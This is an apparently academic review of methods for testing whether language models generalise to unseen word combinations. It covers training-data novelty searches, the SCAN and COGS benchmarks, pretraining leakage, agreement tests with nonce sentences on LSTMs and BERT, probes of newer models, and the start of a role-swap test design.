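In the 30-sentence corpus, "patient" is the subject of "treats" 0 times and of "thanks" 10 times. The corresponding counts are 6 and 4 for "nurse" and 8 and 2 for "doctor". The cosine similarity of these counts is 0.55 between "patient" and "nurse" and 0.24 between "patient" and "doctor", so the nearest seen neighbour of "patient treats" is "nurse treats", at a moderate distance. If the cosine were 0.95, "patient treats" would still be unseen but would be much easier for a similarity-based learner. A test set should include items with near and distant neighbours to show whether accuracy depends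 on the distance.

### What searches of training text have found

McCoy and colleagues built a set of analyses called RAVEN to test whether text generated by language models was new or copied from their training data. The models produced unseen combinations, but less often than the human-written text in their test sets did. For models trained on Wikipedia, 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Among pairs of words in a particular grammatical relation, 7–8% were new in these models' text and 13% in the human text. For GPT-2, the figures for such pairs were 3% and 5%.

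An in-distribution test set contains some unseen combinations, so the generalisation gap slightly understates the difference in performance between seen and unseen combinations. A clean comparison requires removing the unseen combinations from the in-distribution set.

Parser errors can make a word pair look new when it isn't. McCoy and colleagues inspected by hand 100 pairs per model that the parser had flagged as new. For GPT-2, the parser had labelled only 75% correctly. They then checked 60 of the correctly labelled pairs against every training sentence that contained both words, and 54 were truly new. This suggests that only about two-thirds of the flagged pairs were really unseen. They decided not to report numbers for two other measures. One was meant to find words used as a new part of speech, but the training text often contained the same use with the wrong label. The other was meant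 to find new grammatical rules, but every example they inspected was a parser error.

Even a good parser will have this problem, because its mistakes tend to make familiar pairs look new. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs are new and the parser's mistakes make another 10 look new. The parser is wrong about only 1% of all pairs, but a third of the 30 that look new are not. So someone has to read the training sentences that contain both words before a pair goes into the test set, which is practical only if there are few such sentences.

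Searching the training data is a more reliable way to identify unseen combinations than intuition. McCoy and colleagues found the incorrect regular forms of all 92 basic irregular English verbs in GPT-2's training data, although research on how children learn language has often assumed that learners never hear forms like "becomed" or "teached".

Newer tools can search much larger collections. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a public training collection of 334 billion tokens. Their index is a graph whose paths represent stretches of the corpus. The program reads a query one token at a time and, at each token, finds the longest stretch ending there that also occurs in the corpus. Search time depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus, but the index takes up nearly 10 terabytes.

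A test set drawn from the same source as the training data may contain text the model has already seen. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the documents in the Pile's validation set, which is supposed to be separate from the training data, shared a run of at least 50 tokens with that data. For 2.4%, the whole 1,000-token sample appeared in the training data. The researchers therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date as their human baseline. In text from the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, 8% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in the human text, which is the reverse of RAVEN's result for smaller models. For ten-token sequences, Pythia's share of new sequences was lower than the human share (93% against 98%).

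An exact search misses paraphrases. If the training text says that a doctor "received treatment from the patient", the model has read about the event without seeing the test sentence. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes a way to search the complete pre-training text of the small open models SmolLM and SmolLM2 by meaning. The method divides the text into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and uses a second neural network to score how similar each chunk is to a given passage. This could find the paraphrase, but the scoring network might also confuse a patient treating a doctor with a doctor treating a patient, so a person would still have to read the matches.

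### Ways of making the items

One method is random word substitution, which replaces each content word of a real sentence with a random word of the same category. "The doctors near the river smile" might become "the theories near the onion swim". These nonce sentences keep the grammatical structure but lose nearly all the familiar associations, so they are suitable for testing agreement, which applies to nonsense as well. But substitution can also break the grammar, as when "sleeps" replaces "treats" and produces "the doctor sleeps the patient". It is also less suitable for questions about meaning, because readers may not settle on one interpretation of a nonsensical sentence.

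Swapping the subject and object, as in "the nurse thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the nurse", keeps the words and structure the same, so an association learner cannot tell the two sentences apart. The main difficulty is that the swapped sentence is often implausible as well as rare. Choosing pairs in which either party could plausibly act on the other avoids this, provided that one order is absent or very rare in the training data.

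Invented words, as in "the wug treats the doctor", make it easier to ensure a combination is new, although the experimenter should still search the training data for them. But a wrong answer may only mean that the model failed to learn the word.

The experimenter can also decide in advance which combinations to withhold and train the model on the rest. These held-out splits give the most control and are easiest to build with artificial data, where a small grammar generates every sentence. SCAN and COGS are the two best-known examples. Filtered-corpus training applies the same idea to natural text.

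### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The model must translate each command into a series of actions. For "jump thrice" it should output JUMP JUMP JUMP, and for "jump left", LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni first split the commands at random, with 80% for training. The best recurrent network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. Each test command was new as a whole, but its parts were mostly familiar. Even when the network trained on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had occurred in training, alone or as half of a longer command. The random split therefore mostly shows that a network can join familiar halves.

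A harder split withholds one verb's combinations with other words. The training set contains "jump" only by itself, but it includes commands like "walk twice" and "run opposite left" for the other verbs. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left". Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained several networks from scratch on this split. Two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.4% and 0.0%. A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, scored 0.1%. All three had scored at least 99.9% on the random split.

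Scores depend heavily on which word is withheld. When the withheld command was "turn left" instead of "jump", the same three networks scored between 34% and 65%. This is probably because the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practice using it in combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that Lake and Baroni, in follow-up work, recombined familiar words into phrases like "jump around right" and found considerably more evidence of generalisation, though they still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose meanings.

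SCAN covers very little grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English and asked models to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes:

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event whose agent is x₁. The subscripts are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 examples of each of 21 cases.

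Most of the cases need lexical generalisation. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the model must interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The structure is familiar because the training set has plenty of other nouns as objects. Three cases need structural generalisation, where the arrangement is new. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes sentences where they modify the subject, such as "The cake on the table burned".

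The networks scored 96–99% on the in-distribution test set but averaged only 16–35% on the generalisation set. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. Giving the networks 100 training examples of each withheld word instead of one greatly improved accuracy on the lexical cases. Kim and Linzen also found that the same network's average varied by 6–8 percentage points (one standard deviation) when only its random starting point changed, so a single training run is weak evidence of how well a network generalises.

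COGS counts an answer as correct only if every symbol matches, so its scores depend on both understanding the sentence and writing the formulas correctly. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that details of the formulas that are irrelevant to meaning strongly affect the scores, and they built a revised version of COGS that removes some of these details.

### Words the model already met in pre-training

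Many researchers have used SCAN and COGS on pretrained models. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on the benchmark's training set, then test it on the generalisation set. But "hedgehog" and "jump" are ordinary English words, and a model pretrained on web text has almost certainly been trained on sentences about people seeing, feeding and liking hedgehogs. The benchmark withholds "hedgehog" as an object only during fine-tuning, so the combination is not really unseen, and this leakage can inflate the score.

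T5, which Google pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, scored 95.0% on SCAN's "jump" split, where networks trained from scratch scored almost nothing. To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues replaced words with invented strings in COGS, in SCAN's "turn left" split and in a set of geography questions. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while those of the models trained from scratch did not. In earlier experiments, T5's score on COGS had also fallen, from 83% to between 64% and 69%, when the experimenters replaced the withheld words with strings like "bahufowu", which they had confirmed were absent from the pretraining text.

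Leakage doesn't fully explain why pretrained models succeed. BART, another pretrained model, scored only 0.4% on the "jump" split. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pre-training on non-English text, or even on computer code, significantly improved generalisation on both benchmarks. Those models had seen few English sentences about hedgehogs, though code contains some English. Pre-training on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse. So pre-training on language or code seems to teach something useful besides the particular combinations in the test.

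If nobody can search a model's pre-training text, a related collection may serve as a rough guide. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, studied models that match images with captions. The researchers used the captioned-image collection COCO as a stand-in for training data and sorted benchmark items by how much their combinations overlapped with it. They also built an artificial dataset in which they knew which combinations were seen, partly unseen or fully unseen. Accuracy on this dataset fell steadily as the combinations became less familiar.

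### Checking and matching the items

Once the items are written, people who have not seen the intended answers should judge whether each sentence is grammatical and then say what it means, for instance who treated whom. If several readers disagree about an item, the experimenter should drop it, because a model's answer to it would be hard to interpret. Readers can also rate plausibility, so that the experimenter can compare plausible unseen items with implausible ones.

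The in-distribution items then need to match the unseen ones on everything except the combination, including length. In one of Lake and Baroni's tests, the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48. No network averaged more than 20.8% accuracy. The best one rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct length of each answer, so much of its difficulty was in ending answers at the right point. Length also affected Kim and Linzen's results on deeply nested sentences, which have long formulas. Even on the in-distribution test set, their Transformer got only 13% right when the formula was longer than 95 tokens.

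Word frequency is a confound that is easier to overlook. The ordinary COGS test set contains no sentences with "hedgehog" or the other withheld words, which are very rare in the training set. The accuracy gap between this set and the generalization set therefore reflects both the rarity of the words and their new positions. A third set that uses the rare words in their old positions, such as "The hedgehog ate the donut", would separate the two effects.

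The experiments with T5 included such a set. With invented strings, T5 scored 70–78% in the old positions and 74–80% in the new ones. The new positions caused no extra difficulty, so the strings lowered the score because they were hard to handle as words. When the experimenters instead added the withheld words to T5's vocabulary as new entries with random starting values, T5 scored 79% in the old positions and 37% in the new ones. Since it scored nearly 100% on the ordinary test set, about 20 points of the drop came from the unfamiliar words and about 40 from the new positions. At least for invented strings, the fall from 83% is therefore less direct evidence that leakage inflates scores than it seems.

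The easiest way to match items on structure is to write them in pairs from the same template. For each sentence with an unseen subject-verb combination, the experimenter writes one with a seen combination and keeps the tense, modifiers and number of words the same. Swapped sentences match automatically.

### What the training data has to supply

A well-matched test set can still be unreasonably hard if the training data gives too little evidence for the intended generalisation. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that simple changes to SCAN's training distribution gave standard networks near-perfect accuracy on withheld verbs.

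Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measured one such property of the training data. Their version of SCAN has eight verbs, and every command joins two halves with "and" or "after". One verb, say "jump", never occurs in the first half of an "and" command during training. In the test it always does. The experimenters then varied how evenly the verbs were spread over the second half, and measured this by entropy:

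H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v), summed over all verbs v

H ranges from 0 bits, when the second verb is always "jump", to 3 bits, when all eight verbs are equally common in that position. Low entropy makes it hard to separate what "jump" contributes to a command from what the rest of the command does.

The networks were trained on 6,000 commands and tested on 7,056. Accuracy rose with entropy for all three standard designs (a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network). Cutting the Transformer's training set to 3,000 commands at the same entropy made little difference. A network designed to treat all verbs alike did well at every entropy level, so the task was solvable even at 0 bits.

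Entropy does not fully explain accuracy, though. Wold and colleagues raised it either by keeping all the verbs and making their frequencies more even, or by starting with one verb and adding others. At 2 bits, the Transformer scored close to 100% with the first method and about 80% with the second. With the first method, "jump" fills about 63% of the second halves, and the other seven verbs share the rest. With the second, four verbs are equally common in the second half, and the other four never occur there. But the test uses all eight in that position, so half of its items contain a second unseen combination. This could explain some of the difference, so experimenters should count the unseen combinations in each item.

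Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, ask whether the training data in COGS favours the intended answer. They compared an easy case with a hard one, mostly using ReCOGS and a small Transformer trained from scratch. In the easy case, the name "Paula" appears in training only by itself, paired with its logical formula, and the model must then interpret it in sentences. The model got 92% right with "Paula" as subject and 81% with "Paula" as object. Jabbar and colleagues suspected that it recognised "Paula" as a name because its formula had the same form as other names' formulas. When they gave the name a formula like a verb's, accuracy fell to 3% and 19%. When they restored the formula but removed every training sentence with a name as its subject, accuracy was 22% and 40%. The model evidently needed both a sign that "Paula"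 was a name and examples of how names are used in sentences.

In the hard case, "The cake on the table burned", the model scored 1%. Phrases like "on the table" never modify a subject in the training data, which is equally consistent with a rule that they can modify any noun and a rule that they can modify only objects. Languages do have restrictions of this sort. English, for example, allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Jabbar and colleagues then added subjects modified by phrases with "beside", while phrases with "in" and "on" still modified only objects. Accuracy rose to 87%, compared with 4% in the control run. Pretrained T5, which must have read many modified subjects, reached 76% without the added examples.

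They conclude that the original task is unfair because the data doesn't determine the answer. The best counterargument is an experiment by Kim and Smolensky, who taught adults a small invented language in which adjectives modified only objects. The learners extended adjectives to subjects more often than chance would predict. If people prefer the broader rule on the same evidence and a model doesn't, that is a real difference between people and the model. Jabbar and colleagues reply that the adults already knew a language, so they resemble a pretrained model more than one trained from scratch. That seems right. The low score is therefore evidence of what the small Transformer assumes by default, but only weak evidence that it cannot use syntax.

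Results from one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits from four datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between two splits was 0.22, and only 10 of 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Noise explains part of the disagreement, since agreement between repeated runs on the same split was only 0.76. But some reversals are striking. For example, T5 was far ahead of every other model on SCAN's "jump" split, but scored 14.1% on the split with longer action sequences, slightly below a plain LSTM at 15.3%.

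## Testing agreement between words that never appeared together

A model that fails on SCAN or COGS may have trouble with the sentence or with the action codes or formulas it must produce. Tests of subject-verb agreement avoid this ambiguity because they use only the probabilities a language model assigns to words. They also need no fine-tuning, so the same test works on a small recurrent network and on a model with billions of parameters.

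Agreement also suits the question because the words between the subject and the verb don't affect the verb's ending. "The girl thinks" is correct, and so is "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". A noun like "friends", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is an *attractor*.

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) explains why the distance between noun and verb matters. If they are adjacent, a model can get the verb right by learning how often plural nouns come directly before plural verbs. That frequency doesn't help when the words are further apart, and it becomes misleading when an attractor (a noun of the opposite number) comes between them.

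Tal Linzen and two colleagues tested neural networks on agreement in 2016, using sentences from Wikipedia. They concluded that a network trained only to predict words did not learn to handle agreement over a distance, and that it needed explicit training on the task. But in natural sentences, a model can sometimes choose the right verb form by relying on which words tend to occur together. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it can prefer "bark" to "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by testing networks on nonce sentences.

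### Scoring a minimal pair

The tester gives the model the sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two forms. The model is right if

P(thinks | the girl you met … her friends) > P(think | the girl you met … her friends)

A model passes each test item if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. Neither form has to be likely, and in Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences, neither was ever the network's top prediction, which was usually a common word that would have made more sense. BERT reads the words on both sides of a gap, so testers hide the verb and compare the probabilities BERT gives the two forms. Other tests compare the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ only in the verb.

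It would be simpler to choose a cutoff and count every sentence below it as ungrammatical. But a low probability for an odd sentence is not a judgement that the sentence is ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues derive this from their formula for a sentence's probability. Suppose people express a message m with probability P(m) and make a grammatical error with a small probability ε. Then, approximately,

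log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(sentence with one error) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The term A adjusts for the number of possible errors and for how common similar messages are, and Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes P(m), so the comparison works for unusual messages as well as ordinary ones.

For example, suppose an ordinary message has a probability of one in a billion, an odd message has a probability of one in a quadrillion, and errors occur one time in a thousand. Ignoring A, the ordinary message with an error has a probability of one in a trillion, so it is a thousand times more probable than the odd message expressed grammatically. No probability cutoff can therefore separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, but within each pair the grammatical version is a thousand times more probable.

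Hu and colleagues checked the reasoning on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the formula predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. A carelessly chosen pair can therefore mislead. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "he went to the store herself" is not, but a model could reasonably assign the second a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

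Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, so a model that needs one differs from people. The reply is that the tester, not the model, needs the comparison, to separate grammar from everything else that affects probability. The tester could instead ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, but Hu and colleagues note that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn just as much about sentence structure and still be unable to answer.

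Even in a well-made pair, the two verb forms may differ greatly in frequency, and this difference mattered a lot for BERT.

### Recurrent networks on nonsense sentences

Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from grammatically annotated text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian in which at least three words separated two words that had to agree. The pair was often a subject and its verb, but could also be, for instance, two verbs joined by "and". The researchers made nine nonce versions of each sentence by replacing its content words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the network had to prefer "finds" to "find".

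The networks were LSTMs, trained only to predict words in about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For comparison, the experimenters tested an LSTM limited to five words at a time and a conventional model based on counts of sequences of up to five words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonce | Five-word LSTM, nonce | Five-word counts, nonce |
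|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

On nonce sentences, the count-based model did about as well as always choosing the more common verb form. The five-word LSTM used equally little context but did much better, so it must have generalised from word sequences it had seen to similar ones it hadn't. The full LSTM did better still because it could use words further back. These results are good evidence that the LSTMs don't just look up memorised word sequences, but they don't show whether the LSTMs apply a grammatical rule or rely on similarity to sequences they have seen.

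In English, accuracy fell by more than the average when a clause separated the subject from its verb, from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonce ones. When a conjunction joined two verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Some of the originals in that group were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun, and the random replacements tended to remove the ambiguity. The English test had only 41 original sentences, so neither result is very precise. In Italian, accuracy on subject-verb agreement across a clause barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.5%. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English is harder because its words have fewer grammatical endings and more often belong to several parts of speech.

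Native speakers also took the Italian test, seeing each sentence up to the target word and choosing between its two forms. They scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonce sentences, a drop of 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the network. People and the network made some of the same errors. One nonce phrase was meant as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", but the adjective comes last in the Italian, so it can describe either noun. Both people and the network tended to attach it to "rules", which gives an ending that is wrong for the intended structure but grammatical. An error on a nonce sentence is therefore not always a failure to use syntax.

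Among the 68 networks for each language, those that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on agreement. The correlations were between 0.55 and 0.78 in absolute value.

### Counting the pairs BERT had seen

Random replacement makes most noun-verb pairs new, but Gulordava and colleagues did not check which pairs appeared in their training text. Wei and colleagues did this for BERT. They trained their own copies from scratch on Wikipedia alone, a total of 2.3 billion tokens, because Google had trained the original partly on a collection of books that is no longer public. They counted a pair as unseen only if the noun and the verb never occurred in the same sentence, so even a model that learns only word associations would have no direct evidence about the pair.

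Their natural test set contained 23,298 sentences from Wikipedia. For the nonce set, they combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames in the singular and the plural, which gave 7,526,400 sentences such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history". They randomized only the subject and the verb. The table gives the error rates of BERT and two simple strategies.

| Method | Natural, seen pair | Natural, unseen pair | Nonce, seen pair | Nonce, unseen pair |
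|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Look up the noun-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT clearly did more than recall word pairs it had seen. In nonce sentences, where the surrounding words were the same for all pairs, its accuracy was only two percentage points lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones.

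The difference between natural and nonce sentences is much larger, at 12 points for seen pairs. Most of BERT's errors on nonce sentences therefore had little to do with whether the pair was new. Natural sentences are easier partly because they contain other clues to the verb's number, such as another plural verb or a word like "two". A preference for the more common verb form also helps in natural sentences, as the 39% error rate in the first row shows, but it doesn't help in the nonce set, which tests every verb equally often in the singular and the plural.

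BERT strongly preferred the form that was more common in training. In nonce sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. "Combat", for instance, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

A model can be sensitive to the subject and still choose the wrong verb form. Suppose a singular subject multiplies the odds of the singular form by ten. The model will then choose the singular when the two forms are equally common, but if the plural is 16 times as common, the model will still favor the plural by 16 to 10. If a model applied the agreement rule fully, the subject would outweigh almost any difference in frequency.

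Common verbs differ from rare ones in many ways, so Wei and colleagues also changed the training data. They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them, and put back a controlled number before training BERT again. In one series of nine models, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once in one model to 10,000 times in another. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. In another series, one form occurred a fixed number of times (100 or 1,000) while the other varied from 1 to 10,000. As the second form became more common, BERT made more errors on the first. So a verb's rarity itself causes errors, and so does having another form that is much more common.

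To find out why, they trained two probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. One probe read from the gap whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural verb. The other read whether a given verb form was singular or plural. When both forms were equally common, the combined errors of the two probes came close to BERT's own agreement errors. This would be expected if BERT applied an agreement rule but sometimes misjudged which number the sentence needed or which number the verb form had. The results also suggest that BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it was singular or plural, although a single sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" would be enough in principle.

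The noisy rule learner does not explain why BERT made more errors when the other form of the verb was far more frequent, since the probe could identify a verb form's number just as well in those cases. Wei and colleagues concluded that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but has difficulty telling whether rare words are singular or plural and overcoming strong preferences from training. They left open whether, when one verb form is far more frequent, BERT has the rule but the preference overrides it, or BERT has no rule for those cases.

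### Where BERT fell to chance

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) got a less favourable result in *Does BERT really agree?*, where they sorted nonce sentences by structure. They filled each of nine sentence templates from earlier research with random words to make 10,000 sentences. "The window fails" is one of the simple sentences, and "the gift in the origins reflects" has a phrase between the subject and the verb. Any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject.

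BERT did well on most templates without an attractor. The exception was sentences like "the boy knows the girls play", where a reader may at first take "the girls" as the object of "knows". Adding "that" after "knows" solved the problem. With an attractor, BERT handled meaningful sentences well, but its accuracy on nonce sentences fell to about 50%.

A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 0% on the attractor sentences. BERT scored near 50%, so it did not always follow the nearest noun. More likely, the subject and other cues favored different verb forms, and neither consistently determined BERT's choice.

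To see which words mattered, Lasri and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and replaced one word at a time. Replacing the subject or the attractor had little effect on accuracy. Replacing the verb under test or a word close to it, such as the verb of a relative clause, could lower accuracy considerably. In "the cat that chases the mice runs", replacing "chases" with another verb doesn't change the form that "runs" should take. BERT apparently handled attractors partly by relying on familiar words near the verb.

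This may also explain why Wei and colleagues got better results with nonce sentences. They left the words around the subject and verb intact, and their sentences did not always have an attractor. In both studies, BERT generalised to new noun-verb pairs in easy sentences. The studies differ on how far that ability extends. The more demanding test is better evidence on this point, and in that test, in 2022, BERT's agreement was reliable across new words only when the structure was simple.

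### People also make errors on nonsense

Near-chance accuracy looks like a clear failure only if people would get these sentences right, and people make agreement errors too, as in "the key to the cabinets are on the table". Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, measured how much harder agreement becomes when sentences are meaningless.

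The experimenters recruited 300 people online and kept the responses of 270. Each participant saw two sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "the admissions sing" and "the admissions sings", and chose the more correct one. The test had 540 items, 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless for each of the nine structures. The experimenters left out very rare words so that unfamiliar vocabulary would not cause errors, and they mixed in unrelated sentences so that participants would not notice the pattern.

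People did worse on nonsense in every structure except the simplest. The largest drops were mostly in sentences with attractors, but people also had trouble with some complex sentences without them. The structures that were hard for people tended to be hard for BERT too, but its accuracy generally fell further than people's when there was an attractor.

People also lose accuracy on meaningless sentences, so BERT could lose some and still know the grammar. Only its additional loss counts against it. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw two complete sentences side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the verb ending, while BERT had to fill a gap. Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network had lost barely more accuracy than people did, but Italian gives more grammatical clues, and many of the Italian test sentences had no attractor.

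### Newer models

The recurrent networks and BERT are small by current standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Later work has tested larger models, though usually with different methods.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One of their test sets was BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs made from templates, with many sentences that are grammatical but implausible. On the subject-verb agreement pairs, the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability 79–88% of the time. Size made little difference, since the smaller and larger Llama models both scored 82% and both Gemma models scored 83%.

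They then trained a probe on each model's internal activity. The training examples were ordinary sentences and damaged copies in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled words, so the probe got no special training on agreement. It still chose the correct sentence in 88–97% of the agreement pairs. Its advantage over the model's probabilities was larger when the sentences were not in pairs. Probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical agreement sentences with an AUC of only 0.60–0.64 (0.5 is chance), while the probe reached 0.76–0.86.

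The probe could have been detecting implausible sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on pairs such as "the actor won the award" and "the actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. The probe was worse than sentence probability at telling these pairs apart. So the models' internal activity contains information about grammaticality that is partly separate from how likely a sentence is, though the models may not use all of this information when they predict words.

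Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler probe and 25 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Their method averages a model's internal activity over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the model's activity, measured relative to the overall average, points towards θ. The probe has little to adjust, so it is less able to memorise particular sentences. A direction found with one type of grammatical error often worked for other types and, to some degree, for other languages. Plausibility and similar properties did not fully explain the separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These results make it less likely that the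 models have only a separate set of word associations for each construction.

Neither study counted the noun-verb pairs in the training text, which was the most useful step in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues' models trained on 2 to 15 trillion tokens each, so many of the pairs in BLiMP may have occurred in their training text. The results are good evidence that current models represent grammaticality, but less direct evidence about how they handle unseen combinations.

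Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, scrambled the word associations in the training text itself. They turned a large collection of web text into nonce sentences. Then they trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models on either the normal or the altered text and tested each on new text of the same kind. Their measure was the difference in loss, which is the average of −log P over the tokens and is lower for better predictions:

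Δ = loss on altered text − loss on normal text

Ordinary training gave a larger Δ than training that began with 500 steps on an artificial language designed to teach sentence structure. Mita and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model relies more on co-occurrence. The comparison between training methods is informative, but the size of Δ is hard to interpret. Any model would have a Δ above zero, because random content words are difficult to predict even with perfect knowledge of the grammar. The model with the structural training also did no better on grammar, scoring 75.5% on BLiMP compared with 75.8% for the ordinary model.

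A test more distantly related to the nonce test has chatbots use an invented language. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described several such languages to GPT-4o, Qwen3, OLMo and Llama without giving example answers. In one task, the models had to translate between two languages that shared three verb endings but gave them different meanings. The ending "-qw" marked the past in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen3 sometimes matched it exactly when it could reason before answering.

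Performance fell sharply when the invented language used mostly numbers and punctuation marks. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. The experimenters searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models were probably not recalling the answers. Some models can therefore follow a stated rule against familiar patterns, but this gets harder as the symbols become less familiar. Success on this task doesn't guarantee success on English agreement, because the prompt stated the rules here, whereas a model has to work out English agreement from text.

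Chomsky's original example separated grammar from meaning, and a chatbot can also do this when asked. In an informal test described in *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. The results included "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated the two sets about equally meaningless, and they were about equally accurate on both sets at guessing whether a person or a model had written each sentence. The ratings measured meaning, not grammar, so they only partly support Lupyan's conclusion that GPT-5 did the task as well as adults.

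Lupyan also tried base models, which have had only pre-training. They could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but had difficulty writing meaningless or ungrammatical ones. Further training on even a small set of instructions seemed to give models this ability, although the set contained no examples of grammaticality judgements. The base models' difficulty is only weak evidence that they cannot distinguish nonsense from bad grammar, because pre-training teaches a model to produce likely text, and meaningless sentences are unlikely.

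## Testing who did what to whom and words in new constructions

A model can choose every verb form correctly and still get the meaning of a sentence wrong. In "the patient treats the doctor", a model could correctly choose "treats" to match the singular "patient" but still take the doctor to be the one giving treatment. In "the doctors were treated by the patient", "were" agrees with "doctors", the people receiving treatment. Agreement tests therefore don't show whether a model works out who does what from the grammar or assumes the likely roles.

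### The role-swap test

A role-swap test exchanges two nouns and checks whether the model's reading of the event changes with them. Linguists call the one who acts the agent. A good test includes passive sentences, because in a simple active sentence the agent is always the first noun. Two shortcuts compare with grammar as follows:

| Way of finding the agent | the doctor treats the patient | the patient treats the doctor | the patient is treated by the doctor | the doctor is treated by the patient |
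|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likelier agent | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Pick the first noun | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Use the grammar | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Both shortcuts score 50% on the full set, but picking the first noun would score 100% on the active sentences alone.

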